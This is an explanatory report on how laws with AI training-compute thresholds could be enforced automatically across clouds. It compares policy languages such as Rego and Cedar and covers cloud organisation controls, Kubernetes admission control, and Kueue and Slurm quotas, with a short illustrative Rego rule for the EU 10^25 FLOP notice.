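# Enforcing AI compute-use rules across different clouds and chips

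## What compute rules require and who can apply them

A compute rule is a law or policy that attaches a duty or limit to the computing power behind an AI model. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under each, once training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations, the developer must give the authorities or the public a notice, a safety framework or a report. Training takes place in data centres full of specialised chips, which many developers rent from other companies. To enforce a rule during training, rather than through paperwork months later, a government would need software that works the same way on rented machines from many manufacturers. No publicly documented system does all of this, though parts of one exist.

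### Operations, chips and clusters

These laws measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. An inspector can work out a cluster's top speed from its equipment list, but calculating total compute also requires knowing how long the machines ran and how heavily they were used.

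Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA and AMD graphics processors, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. If one such chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and a job achieves 40 percent of that peak (its utilisation), ten thousand of them would reach the three totals that matter in current law as follows: 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in nine and a half months.

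Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters. It starts with pre-training on large and varied data. Developers then usually add fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. A single request takes very little compute, but the total for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the same article. A customer's overall chip use is therefore a poor guide to whether it has crossed a training threshold.

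Each layer of a rented cluster yields a different sort of record. The lowest layer is the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. A handful of AI chips share a server, or node, with ordinary processors and memory, and the operator can see there how busy the chips are. A fast network joins the nodes so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The control plane, a layer above the hardware, is the software through which a cloud receives, approves and places requests for machines and jobs. It records who asked for what, and for how long. The customer account links all of this to a name, a contract and a bill. Measurements come mostly from the lower layers and names from the upper ones, so enforcing any rule about how much training a particular company has done requires combining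 the two.

### The thresholds in law

The lower of the EU AI Act's two compute thresholds comes from guidance, not from the Act itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its "provider", meaning the company that puts the model on the market and not the cloud that hosts it, must then adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and keep technical documentation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers computational resources and energy consumption. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

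The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category, while a smaller model can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve compute well in advance, under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts and, if the estimate falls below the threshold, keep tracking it. The notice gives the provider's estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated; a later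 section compares the methods across chips. The provider must also evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that never reached it. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

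These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these covered security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and summaries of training data, but not compute figures.

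California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a slightly broader unit than the EU's. Under the enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU total also includes synthetic data generation before deployment, so the same model can have a different total under each law.

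A developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above California's compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its group's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Compute determines which developers are covered, but the statute's lists of required contents don't include a compute figure. The legislature seems to have noticed this difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

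New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same 10^26 threshold, counting method and revenue test. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Here too the statutory list contains no compute figure, although the new state office that runs the scheme may ask for more. The office's registration portal is already open. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum that records, among other things, their "computing assumptions". Illinois has a similar law that starts on the same day, with independent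 audits to follow in January 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

So far, only a handful of models exceed the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. People could read each file for a handful of training efforts, but that becomes harder with 200.

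The United States had a federal compute threshold until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 Gbit/s. A cluster of that capacity would hold 100,000 of the hypothetical chips used earlier. Networking speed matters because many chips with slow links between them cannot easily train one model together. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can administer compute reporting and that clouds can do their part of the work. That seems generous for an order that lasted less than fifteen months, and Ansari concedes that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against a developer with a reason to mislead. The Trump administration's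 own executive order on frontier models sets up a voluntary scheme and, according to Crowell & Moring, leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none is law.

### Four kinds of rule

"Compute rule" covers four different demands, and software that can apply one of them may be useless for another.

| Kind of rule | What it demands | Data needed to apply it |
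|---|---|---|
| Cap | Training stays below a set total | A running count for one model, current enough to stop the job in time |
| Reporting duty | Someone notifies an authority at a threshold | A forecast before training, or a total during or after it |
| Ban on certain customers | The provider refuses service to particular parties | Legal identity, ownership and location |
| Record-keeping duty | Someone keeps usage data for later inspection | Stored usage figures, linked to a customer or a model |

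A cap is the hardest rule to apply because even an accurate count is useless if it arrives too late to stop the computation at the limit. None of the laws above includes a cap. Researchers have proposed chips that halt after a fixed number of operations, but Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development and cites a finding that no working prototype exists.

Reporting duties are less strict. The EU lets providers estimate their compute and gives them two weeks to report it, so the Commission still gets what it needs if the estimate is off by a few percent, unless the model is close to the threshold.

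A ban on certain customers may not require counting operations, because a cloud that meters every chip perfectly would still break the ban by renting to a banned company. US export controls, including the remote access rule of November 2026, which a later section covers, are the main source of such bans.

Record keeping requires no decision at the time. Investigators can use the records later to reconstruct a training run or add up what one customer did across several clouds. The EU's documentation duty is a record-keeping rule, but it applies to the model's developer. Executive Order 14110 focused more on cloud providers and called for identity checks on their foreign customers.

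### The four roles of a compute provider

Most of the data in that table already passes through the companies that rent out accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) starts from this and proposes that these compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It argues that governments otherwise depend on what developers choose to report, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. As precedents, it cites airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding on the state's behalf, and banks, which do comparable work against money laundering.

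Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers would protect models, training data and infrastructure against theft and attack. As record keepers, they would hold high-level data on each customer's compute use. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has reported, for example whether a customer above a threshold has filed the required notice. As enforcers, they would restrict or refuse compute to customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as a separate matter, which the law would have to require.

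What is possible today differs by role. Cloud providers already protect their infrastructure and keep billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Ansari rates these records as deployable now but with a large gap, since each provider has records only for its own machines and nobody's records cover chips a developer owns and runs itself. Heim and colleagues think the same data would probably let a provider tell large-scale training from other work and estimate how much compute the training used. They do not claim that a provider could see what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Verifying compliance with a training threshold and enforcing it are still proposals.

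There are good reasons to doubt the scheme, some of them raised by its proponents. Customers may move to countries with laxer oversight, so the plan depends on adoption by several governments. Closer monitoring could lose American clouds foreign business, especially from public bodies that worry about confidentiality. The largest providers are also often AI developers themselves or close partners of one, as Microsoft is of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are of Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, so that a provider could not avoid them on the grounds that it is not a customer. This would close a gap in coverage, but someone outside would still have to check the provider, because a company is not an impartial judge of its own training run.

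### From a threshold to an automatic decision

An automated rule needs five connected parts, regardless of who does the checking. The first is a coded rule, which is a condition that software can test. For the EU's 10^25 notice, the condition would be that a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is a measurement of the compute used so far. The third is an identity that links this total to a particular model and company. The fourth is a policy engine, a program that compares the record with the rule and returns a decision such as "notice due". The fifth is an enforcement point, a system that sends the notice, files the record or, under a stricter law, refuses the next job.

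The chain fails if any part is missing. If an accurate count is recorded under the wrong customer's name, the notice goes to the wrong company. A correct decision is logged but has no effect without an enforcement point to carry it out.

Under current laws, developers count the operations used to train their own models, decide whether they are covered and file their own paperwork. Ansari's review of the EU, US and UK approaches found that all of them relied on self-reported compute and that none had an independent technical way to check the figures. The AI Office can now demand a developer's documentation, but the developer writes that documentation itself. The Office can also evaluate the model, which may show a lot about what it can do but little about how many operations were used to train it.

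## Writing a compute rule as code

Cloud companies already use software to apply written rules about who may open a file or start a machine. They keep these rules separate from the programs the rules govern, in a form they can test and update. Engineers call this policy as code. A regulator could write a compute threshold the same way, although the published examples concern file access, cloud settings and hospital data.

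### From facts to a decision

*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) explains how a policy engine works through the example of a company that wants a label on every machine it rents from Amazon, so that it can track costs. Before the machines start, the engine receives a list of them and returns a message for each one that lacks the label. The enforcement point can then stop the deployment.

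*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping rules out of application code because rules embedded there are hard to write correctly, audit and change. For a compute law, ease of auditing is probably the most important reason, because an inspector can read a page of rules but not a cloud's entire scheduling software.

Many of these engines were built for access requests, where a rule runs when somebody asks for something. Reporting duties are harder to handle because a model can pass 10^25 FLOP in the middle of a job, when nobody is making a request. Another program therefore has to call the engine every day or whenever the total changes. XACML, an older policy language from the standards body OASIS, has a partial remedy. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines an "obligation" as an operation that the enforcement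 point should perform along with a decision. A cloud could approve a customer's next job and, as an obligation, send the notice, but the notice would have to wait for that job.

### What the main languages can express and prove

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose open-source engine whose rules are written in Rego. Amazon Web Services developed Cedar and uses it at scale in its own products. ODRL, a 2018 standard from the web standards body W3C, describes terms of use for digital content.

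| Language | Possible answers | When a needed fact is missing | What tools can prove about a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rego | Any value the author defines | The rule has no result unless the author sets a default | Very little; authors rely on tests |
| Cedar | Allow or Deny | The affected policy drops out of the decision | Whether two versions give the same answer to every possible request |
| XACML | Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable | Indeterminate, if the author marked the fact as required | Some properties, for parts of the language |
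| ODRL | No fixed set; policies state permissions, prohibitions and duties | Depends on the software that evaluates the policy | Conflicts and relative strictness, with research methods |

Rego fits a reporting threshold most easily because it can do the arithmetic and return "notify" as an answer. That flexibility also makes policies harder to read. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego has no built-in notion of "allow" or "deny", so each policy author invents a convention that later readers have to work out. They also note that Rego lacks a formal semantics. Proofs about a policy depend on having this complete mathematical definition of what the policy means.

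Cedar allows less of that freedom in order to make proofs possible. Its designers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to show that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy and that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. A separate tool translates two sets of policies into logic and searches for a request on which they differ. In one example, an edit meant to stop interns from creating task lists also stopped them from viewing the lists they owned, and the tool can produce a request that exposes the mistake. Translating and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average.

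Cedar is awkward for a compute threshold. Its whole numbers are 64 bits long and stop near 9.2 × 10^18, so 10^25 doesn't fit unless the record uses a larger unit. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a policy can multiply a number only by a constant, so another program would have to calculate the compute total first. Cedar also gives only two answers, which is too few when the total is too uncertain to place above or below the threshold. A caller could get round this by asking separately whether the total is certainly above the threshold and whether it is certainly below.

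Missing data can let a forbidden job run. Cedar ignores any policy that hits an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Suppose one policy permits registered customers to run jobs, and another forbids jobs for any model over the compute threshold unless a notice has been filed. If the compute figure is missing, the second policy hits an error, the first still applies and the job goes ahead. Cedar's checking tool can catch this in advance by rejecting any policy that reads an optional field without first testing whether it is there. The policy's author must still decide how to treat a missing figure.

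Cedar was also 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. The difference hardly matters for a compute rule that runs once a day, as opposed to a website that checks permissions on every click, because Rego's median times in one of those tests were all under a millisecond. Most of the people who ran the comparison worked for Amazon Web Services, and they call their judgment of readability subjective.

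XACML and ODRL have useful vocabulary but weaker tools. XACML separates "Indeterminate", when the engine cannot reach an answer, from "NotApplicable", when no policy covers the request. ODRL treats a duty as a basic type of rule, which suits a law that requires a notice, and W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) lets an industry add its own terms through a "profile". But *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) reports that ODRL still lacked a comprehensive formal semantics, and proposes one. Until the community agrees on a semantics, two programs could interpret the same ODRL policy differently.

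### The 10^25 notice in fourteen lines

Before anyone can code a rule such as "notify the regulator when a model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP", they have to rewrite it as a record with separate fields.

| Field | Example | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company registration number | Which company in a group counts as the developer |
| Model | A permanent identifier | Which training runs belong to the model |
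| Compute so far | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Which operations the law counts |
| Margin of error | 0.10, meaning 10 percent either way | How to calculate the margin |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | Whether this is the date of measurement or of crossing |
| Required action | Notify, no notice yet, or refer to a person | Who receives each answer |

The first five fields are inputs and the last is the engine's output. The Rego version below is illustrative, not official. A "#" starts a comment.

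```rego
package compute_notice
threshold := 1e25                        # FLOP
default action := "refer to a person"    # used if no rule below applies
low := input.flop * (1 - input.margin)   # bottom of the error range
high := input.flop * (1 + input.margin)  # top of the error range
usable if {                              # all of these must hold
    input.developer != ""
    input.model != ""
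    input.date != ""
    input.flop > 0
    input.margin >= 0
}
action := "notify" if { usable; low > threshold }
action := "no notice yet" if { usable; high <= threshold }
```

The engine first works out the lowest and highest totals that fit the estimate, then checks that the record is usable. If the lowest total exceeds the threshold, the engine returns "notify". If the highest total doesn't exceed it, the engine returns "no notice yet". In every other case, the default on the third line sends the record to a person.

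With a 10 percent margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP means the true figure could be anywhere from 7.2 to 8.8 × 10^24. That whole range is below the threshold, so no notice is due. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 gives a range of 1.08 to 1.32 × 10^25, which is entirely above the threshold, so the developer must notify. The table's estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 gives a range of 8.55 × 10^24 to 1.045 × 10^25. The threshold falls within that range, so a person has to review the case.

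### The need for a third answer

Many policies have only two answers and choose one of them when data are missing. *Rego Keyword*, a guide from Styra, the company that created OPA, shows an access rule that defaults to "false" when a field is missing, so the engine refuses the request. Wrongly refusing access to a file is usually the safe mistake, but neither default is safe for a reporting duty. If a missing figure means "no notice", the developer with the worst records never has to report. If it means "notify", the regulator receives notices about models that may be far below the threshold.

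Rego can represent a missing value, but only if the rule's author plans for it. In Open Policy Agent's official documentation, *Policy Language*, a rule that refers to a missing value is "undefined", which is different from false. A program that receives no result might treat it as a refusal, an approval or a fault. The default in the example removes that ambiguity by giving these cases a named result and specifying where they go next.

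The error range is a separate reason for the third answer, since it can apply even when every field is present and correct. For a threshold T and a margin m, the example refers every estimate above T/(1 + m) but no higher than T/(1 − m). With a 10 percent margin, that covers estimates from about 0.91 to 1.11 × 10^25. With a 30 percent margin, it covers 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25, a band more than three times as wide. Better measurement therefore reduces human work. The regulator should also specify how developers calculate the margin, because otherwise two companies with identical runs could get different answers.

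Referring a borderline case to a reviewer would not pause the EU's two-week deadline, so the reviewer needs a shorter one. A cautious regulator could instead ask for a notice whenever the high figure passes the threshold, and refer only cases with incomplete records. That would change one line of the code but would bring in more notices about models that turn out to be below the threshold.

### Why the shared record matters more than the language

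A programmer could translate the fourteen lines into another language in an afternoon, but getting several cloud providers and developers to agree on what "compute so far" means would take much longer. California and the EU count different operations, so a record used for both laws needs to state the counting method as well as the number.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML that no longer depends on XML, reaches a similar conclusion about access control. Enforcement points come in many forms and won't all send requests in the same format. Rewriting each policy for every format would be inefficient, so the draft defines one standard form for requests and answers, with a converter for any system that uses another. Policy authors can then write and analyse a policy without knowing where it will run.

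The choice of policy language still matters when a record is incomplete. Given the same record, Rego may return nothing, XACML may return "Indeterminate" and Cedar may ignore the policy. A shared format therefore needs shared test cases that specify the correct answer for each such record.

Three existing report formats could hold part of the record. OSCAL, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes security requirements, how a system meets them and what an assessor found. An OSCAL file could list the compute rule as a requirement and include the assessor's finding. OSCAL has no built-in field for training compute, but users can add custom properties.

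SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for listing the components of a piece of software, and both now cover AI models. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 (2024) has fields for the type of model, its settings, a free-text description of its training, and the energy used for training, fine-tuning and inference. It can also link a model to its training data. CycloneDX 1.6 (2024) includes a model card with the architecture and datasets, and records energy use separately for activities such as training and fine-tuning. It can also hold compliance claims, with evidence and a confidence score.

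These versions of SPDX and CycloneDX have no dedicated field for total training operations, the margin of error or the legal counting method. Energy use cannot substitute for the total because chips differ in how many operations they perform per kilowatt-hour. A developer could put the total in a free-text field or a custom property, but if each company chose its own name and definition, the policy engine would again have to read incompatible records. A small common extension would solve this. It would need fields for the total, its lower and upper bounds, the counting method and its version, the period covered, the identifiers of the model and developer, and the name of whoever made the measurement.

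### Versions, tests and conflicting laws

Laws change, and New York has already rewritten an Act that is not yet in force. An engine has to check each record against the rule that applied at the time, so each coded rule needs a start date, an end date and a version number. The engine should store each decision with the rule version and the exact record it used, so that an auditor can repeat the decision years later.

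Tests show whether a new version of the rule behaves as intended. Rego's "with" keyword replaces the real input with made-up input, so authors can test the rule without touching live data. The cases most worth testing are a total of exactly 10^25, which the EU rule doesn't catch because it requires more than that; a range that includes values above and below the threshold; and records that are each missing a different field. If the regulator published these cases with the correct answers, each cloud provider could use any engine and still show that it applied the rule correctly.

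Unlike tests, Cedar's comparison tool covers every possible request. It can prove that tidying the code has changed no decisions, or find a request that the old and new versions treat differently after the code is updated for a change in the law. It can't show that the first version matched the statute, so lawyers still have to judge that.

When several laws apply to one model, the developer often has to meet the requirements of all of them. A developer above both the EU and New York thresholds has duties under both laws, so the engine should return a set of duties rather than choose between them. In Rego, several rules can add items to one set, but if two rules give different values to a single result, the engine reports an error. Open Policy Agent gives the example of a user called Bob who appears on two lists, one allowing him 32 gigabytes of memory and the other 4. If a compute rule produces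 this kind of error, a person should review it.

Meeting the stricter duty sometimes satisfies the looser one. Reporting a safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, if the same event triggers both duties. Salas and colleagues define such comparisons for ODRL, so that software can detect whether one policy is equivalent to, more restrictive than or more permissive than another.

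True conflicts arise when one law requires what another forbids, for example if one country requires a cloud to hand over usage records that another country bars it from exporting. Policy languages have settings for resolving such conflicts. In XACML and its successor, "deny-overrides" lets a single refusal win, "permit-overrides" lets a single approval win and "first-applicable" uses the first rule in the list that applies. An ODRL working draft, W3C (2016), let policy writers choose whether permissions win, prohibitions win or the policy is invalid, with invalidity as the default. Any of these settings can be sensible for rules inside one company. Between two countries, letting permissions or prohibitions win would mean that a software setting determines whose law prevails, so treating the policy as invalid is the better model.

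Software can at least find many of these clashes in advance. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing two conditions. It uses an outside reference list, such as a catalogue of places, to translate each condition into the set of things that satisfy it. The method returns "Compatible" if the two sets overlap, "Conflict" if they provably don't, and "Unknown" if the list doesn't have enough information to tell.

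The main example is a Bavarian library that shares German-language manuscripts for non-commercial use within Europe. A French archive requests access from France, in French, for scientific research. The locations are compatible, but the languages conflict. The result for purpose is "Unknown" because the reference list classes scientific research as research and development, which it does not mark as commercial or non-commercial. The method also returns "Unknown", never a false conflict, when two organisations use different lists and a term in one has no counterpart in the other. More information can change "Unknown" to compatible or conflicting, but it cannot reverse either of those results.

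A cross-border compute rule needs that behaviour for terms such as a customer's location or the purpose of a job. Mustafa and colleagues ran 154 test problems, and two independent theorem provers agreed on all of them. The agreement is good evidence that the logic works, but not that the reference lists match the law, since the method assumes that the lists contain no false statements. The method also doesn't determine whether a duty has come due.

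### How people use policy as code today

Foalem and colleagues provide the best numbers on adoption. In a March 2025 web search, they found 28 tools and kept the nine that were open source and built mainly for writing policies as code. They then found files written for those nine tools in 5,942 GitHub projects. Removing inactive and little-noticed projects left 399, with 12,152 policy files. To learn what the policies were for, they had a language model propose categories for a sample of 373 files and checked the results by hand.

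OPA accounted for 62 percent of the policy files and appeared in 29 percent of the projects, while Cedar appeared in 4 percent of projects. About 85 percent of projects used only one tool, which is another reason to standardise the record and let each cloud keep its own engine. The main purpose was security for 65 percent of the policies and compliance for 21 percent.

The compliance figure is weak evidence of experience with legislation, because the category covers any internal standard, and typical examples are a missing label or a badly formatted file. More than a third of the projects were tutorials, demonstrations or other documentation. Only six of the 399 managed the training and deployment of AI models, and one more was an AI research project. The sample also leaves out private code, where a large cloud provider would keep its own rules. The tools are mature, but there is little public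 evidence that anyone uses them to govern AI training.

*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a shared design for AI. Its contributors come from organizations including the industry consortium MLCommons, Google, Intel, NVIDIA and the French research institute Inria. It proposes that groups of experts collect requirements in a field, turn them into reusable policy templates, test and review the templates in the open, release them, and later update or archive them.

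In this design, a user gathers evidence and submits it to the policy engine. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the engine issues a "capability package", a digital permit for one operation. A "guardian" program that protects the data or model checks who issued the permit before allowing the operation. In the main example, a researcher who wants a hospital's dataset presents signatures from the responsible staff and a receipt for the fee. The engine checks that both belong to the same person and issues a permit to download the data.

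The guardian does not need to interpret the policy, so the hospital can change its conditions by updating the policy in one place and leaving the guardian alone. This would be useful for compute rules, because a regulator could revise a threshold without asking every cloud to rebuild its systems. The evidence might be a signed compute total, and the permit might allow the next training job. But the blueprint is an untested design, and its worked examples concern medical data. It also shares the weakness of access control described earlier, because it does nothing until a user asks for a permit.

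### Legal terms that code cannot decide

Kassem and colleagues list "unique interpretability" among the benefits of turning requirements into code. Code does have only one interpretation, but it may be the programmer's rather than the court's. Numbers, dates and list membership translate well into code, but many of the terms that determine whether a compute rule applies do not.

The EU's two-week deadline can start running when a provider learns that its model will pass the threshold. An engineer's forecast might show this in March, a manager might read the forecast in April, and the board might approve the full run in May. Software can record all three dates and count two weeks from any of them, but it can't determine which date is when the company knew.

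The phrase "on behalf of" raises a similar problem. Suppose a rule covers anyone who rents chips on behalf of a banned company. A program can compare the customer's name and declared owners with a list. But whether a contractor with several clients is acting for one of them depends on contracts, instructions and payments, and competent lawyers may disagree. Someone still has to make that judgment before filling in a field called "acting for".

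When a rule depends on such a term, the engine can still detect this, send the case to a qualified person and wait for a signed, dated answer that includes reasons and an expiry date. It can then treat that answer as a fact in later decisions and request a new one when the customer's ownership changes. The hospital blueprint's second example works similarly. The software checks the choice of algorithm and the number of participants, while a trusted third party verifies what the researcher intends to do.

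Nobody has published a trial on real training records, so the number of cases that would need human review is unknown. Most cloud jobs use far less than 10^25 FLOP, and an engine could clear those without a person as long as it can link them to the right model. The hard cases would come mainly from the largest developers, which have the most complicated corporate structures and the most reason to contest a decision.

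## Applying one policy on different clouds

Suppose a developer wants 512 accelerators for a training job. Clouds usually rent these chips in machines that hold eight each, so the developer orders 64 machines. Software can apply a rule to this request at five points: a check before the order is sent, the cloud's organisation-wide controls, the cluster software that accepts the job, the scheduler that decides when it runs, and monitoring during the run. Engineers already use all five, mostly for security and cost control.

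### Checking the order before anyone sends it

Many companies describe the machines they want in a text file. A tool such as Terraform reads the file and lists what it will create. A policy engine can check this plan before the tool sends anything to the cloud. The cost label example in the previous section works this way.

The plan is a convenient place to apply a rule about size because it lists all 64 machines together. An engine with a table of machine types can multiply 64 by eight, then refuse the order or ask for approval. The plan doesn't show how long the machines will run, or which model they will train unless the company requires a label for it. The check covers only orders that go through the company's own process, so it is mainly useful for catching mistakes before they cost money.

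### The cloud's organisation-wide controls

The order then reaches the cloud's control plane. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each let a customer set rules that cover all its accounts or projects.

| Control | Data a rule can test | What it can refuse | Accelerator type | Accelerator count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policies | Details of the request, such as machine type, region, tags and purchase option | The request | Only through the machine type | Not at launch; a machine count is available for capacity reservations |
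| Azure Policy | Properties of the resource, such as size, location and tags | Creating or changing the resource, and some actions on it | Only through the machine size | Only per machine, through its size |
| Google Cloud Organization Policy | Listed fields of the resource, such as machine type, zone and labels | Creating or changing the resource | Yes, in its own field | Yes, but per machine |

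When someone asks AWS to launch machines, the service assembles a description of who is asking, for what action, on which resource and under what conditions. A policy can use only the information in that description at the time of the call, as AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* explains. For a launch, the conditions AWS lists include the machine type and whether the customer is buying on-demand, spot (spare) or pre-booked capacity. None covers the number of machines, so a policy can't allow a request for one machine and deny an otherwise identical request for 64. A policy can still ban a type of machine altogether, and one in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* denies every launch except those of a single small type.

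AWS instead uses quotas to limit how many machines a customer can launch. One launch cannot exceed the account's quota for that machine type in that region (AWS, *maxCount*). AWS sets the default quotas, and customers can ask for increases (AWS, *Amazon EC2 service quotas*). The units are awkward for a compute rule because AWS counts spot machines in virtual processors, grouped by machine family (AWS, *Spot Instance Limits*). An AWS machine with eight NVIDIA H100s has 192 virtual processors, so an order for 512 accelerators would count as 12,288 virtual processors. Even so, when a customer requests a higher quota, AWS already decides how much hardware that customer may use at once.

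Azure Policy checks a request for a new machine against the customer's rules before Azure passes the request to the service that creates the machine, according to Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*. Microsoft supplies a ready-made rule that denies any machine size not on an approved list.

Google's control comes closest to what a compute rule needs. Google Cloud's *Custom constraints* lists separate fields for the type and number of accelerators attached to each virtual machine. A thorough rule would also check the machine type, because some types come with accelerators built in. For a group of machines, the only fields are its name, description and network ports. A rule can therefore block a machine with eight accelerators, but it can't use these fields to total the accelerators across 64 such machines.

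None of the three has a field for the compute a model has already used, so a shared policy needs that arithmetic done elsewhere. One workable design keeps the previous section's fourteen-line rule in a central engine, which writes the result as a label, such as "clear", "review" or "blocked", on the customer's account or project. Each cloud's own policy then tests only that label. The clouds can already do this. AWS gives an example of a policy that tests a user's cost-centre tag, and Google Cloud gives one that requires a cost-centre label on each machine. The cloud-specific part would shrink to a few lines that rarely change, but anyone who could edit the label could change the outcome.

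### Kubernetes admission control

Once the machines are running, many developers manage them with Kubernetes, open-source software that places packaged programs on a cluster. Every request to the cluster goes through a program called the API server. During a stage called admission control, the API server can change or refuse a request before storing it.

1. The user sends the API server a description of the job: 64 copies of a program, each needing eight accelerators.
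2. The API server checks who the user is and whether that user may create jobs.
3. "Mutating" admission controllers can change the description, for example by adding a missing label.
4. "Validating" admission controllers accept or refuse the result. Some are built in, while others are separate programs that the API server calls over the network through a "webhook".
5. If every controller accepts, the API server stores the job and the scheduler looks for machines with enough free accelerators.

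Gatekeeper is a webhook that connects Open Policy Agent to Kubernetes and can run rules written in Rego. Kyverno is similar but uses rules in YAML, the format Kubernetes users already write job descriptions in. Kubernetes also has built-in validating policies, which run inside the API server and so don't need a separate program. They use the Common Expression Language, as Google's custom constraints do, so a simple condition could move between the two with little changed except field names. The built-in policies can't query an outside database, so for a rule on cumulative compute, another program would first have to copy the model's compute total into the cluster.

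*Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN* (Ali, Imran and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team installed Gatekeeper on a cluster that runs central data services for one of the physics laboratory's experiments. The team took many of its rules from a public library. One keeps the number of copies of a program within a set range, another limits the processor time and memory each copy may use, and a third accepts software only from approved sources. A rule limiting a program to 64 copies with eight accelerators each would have the same form. The team's aim was security, though, and the paper does not report how many requests the rules refused or how much delay the checks added.

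A compute rule should examine the whole job. If a job runs 64 copies of a program with eight accelerators each, the job description contains both numbers, so the rule can multiply them to get the total. The description of a single copy includes only the eight accelerators. Different kinds of training job store the number of copies in different fields, so the rule needs a version for each kind the cluster accepts.

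### Quotas in Kueue and Slurm

A job that passes admission may still have to wait. Kueue, an add-on for Kubernetes, queues jobs until there is room for them. An administrator gives each queue a quota for each type of hardware, for example 256 H100s, and can let teams borrow what others aren't using. With that quota and nothing to borrow, the 512-accelerator job waits. Kueue can also require an outside program to approve a job before it starts, and this approval step is a natural place to connect a compute policy engine. Kueue's quotas limit how many accelerators a team uses at once, but they don't track how many operations the team has run since January.

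Slurm, the scheduler on many supercomputers, can set both kinds of limit, capping the accelerators an account uses at the same time and the accelerator-minutes it accumulates. The cumulative cap is the closest thing in ordinary cluster software to a legal compute limit. When an account reaches that cap, Slurm can stop its running jobs. With a stricter setting, Slurm starts a job only if the job's full requested time fits within what remains.

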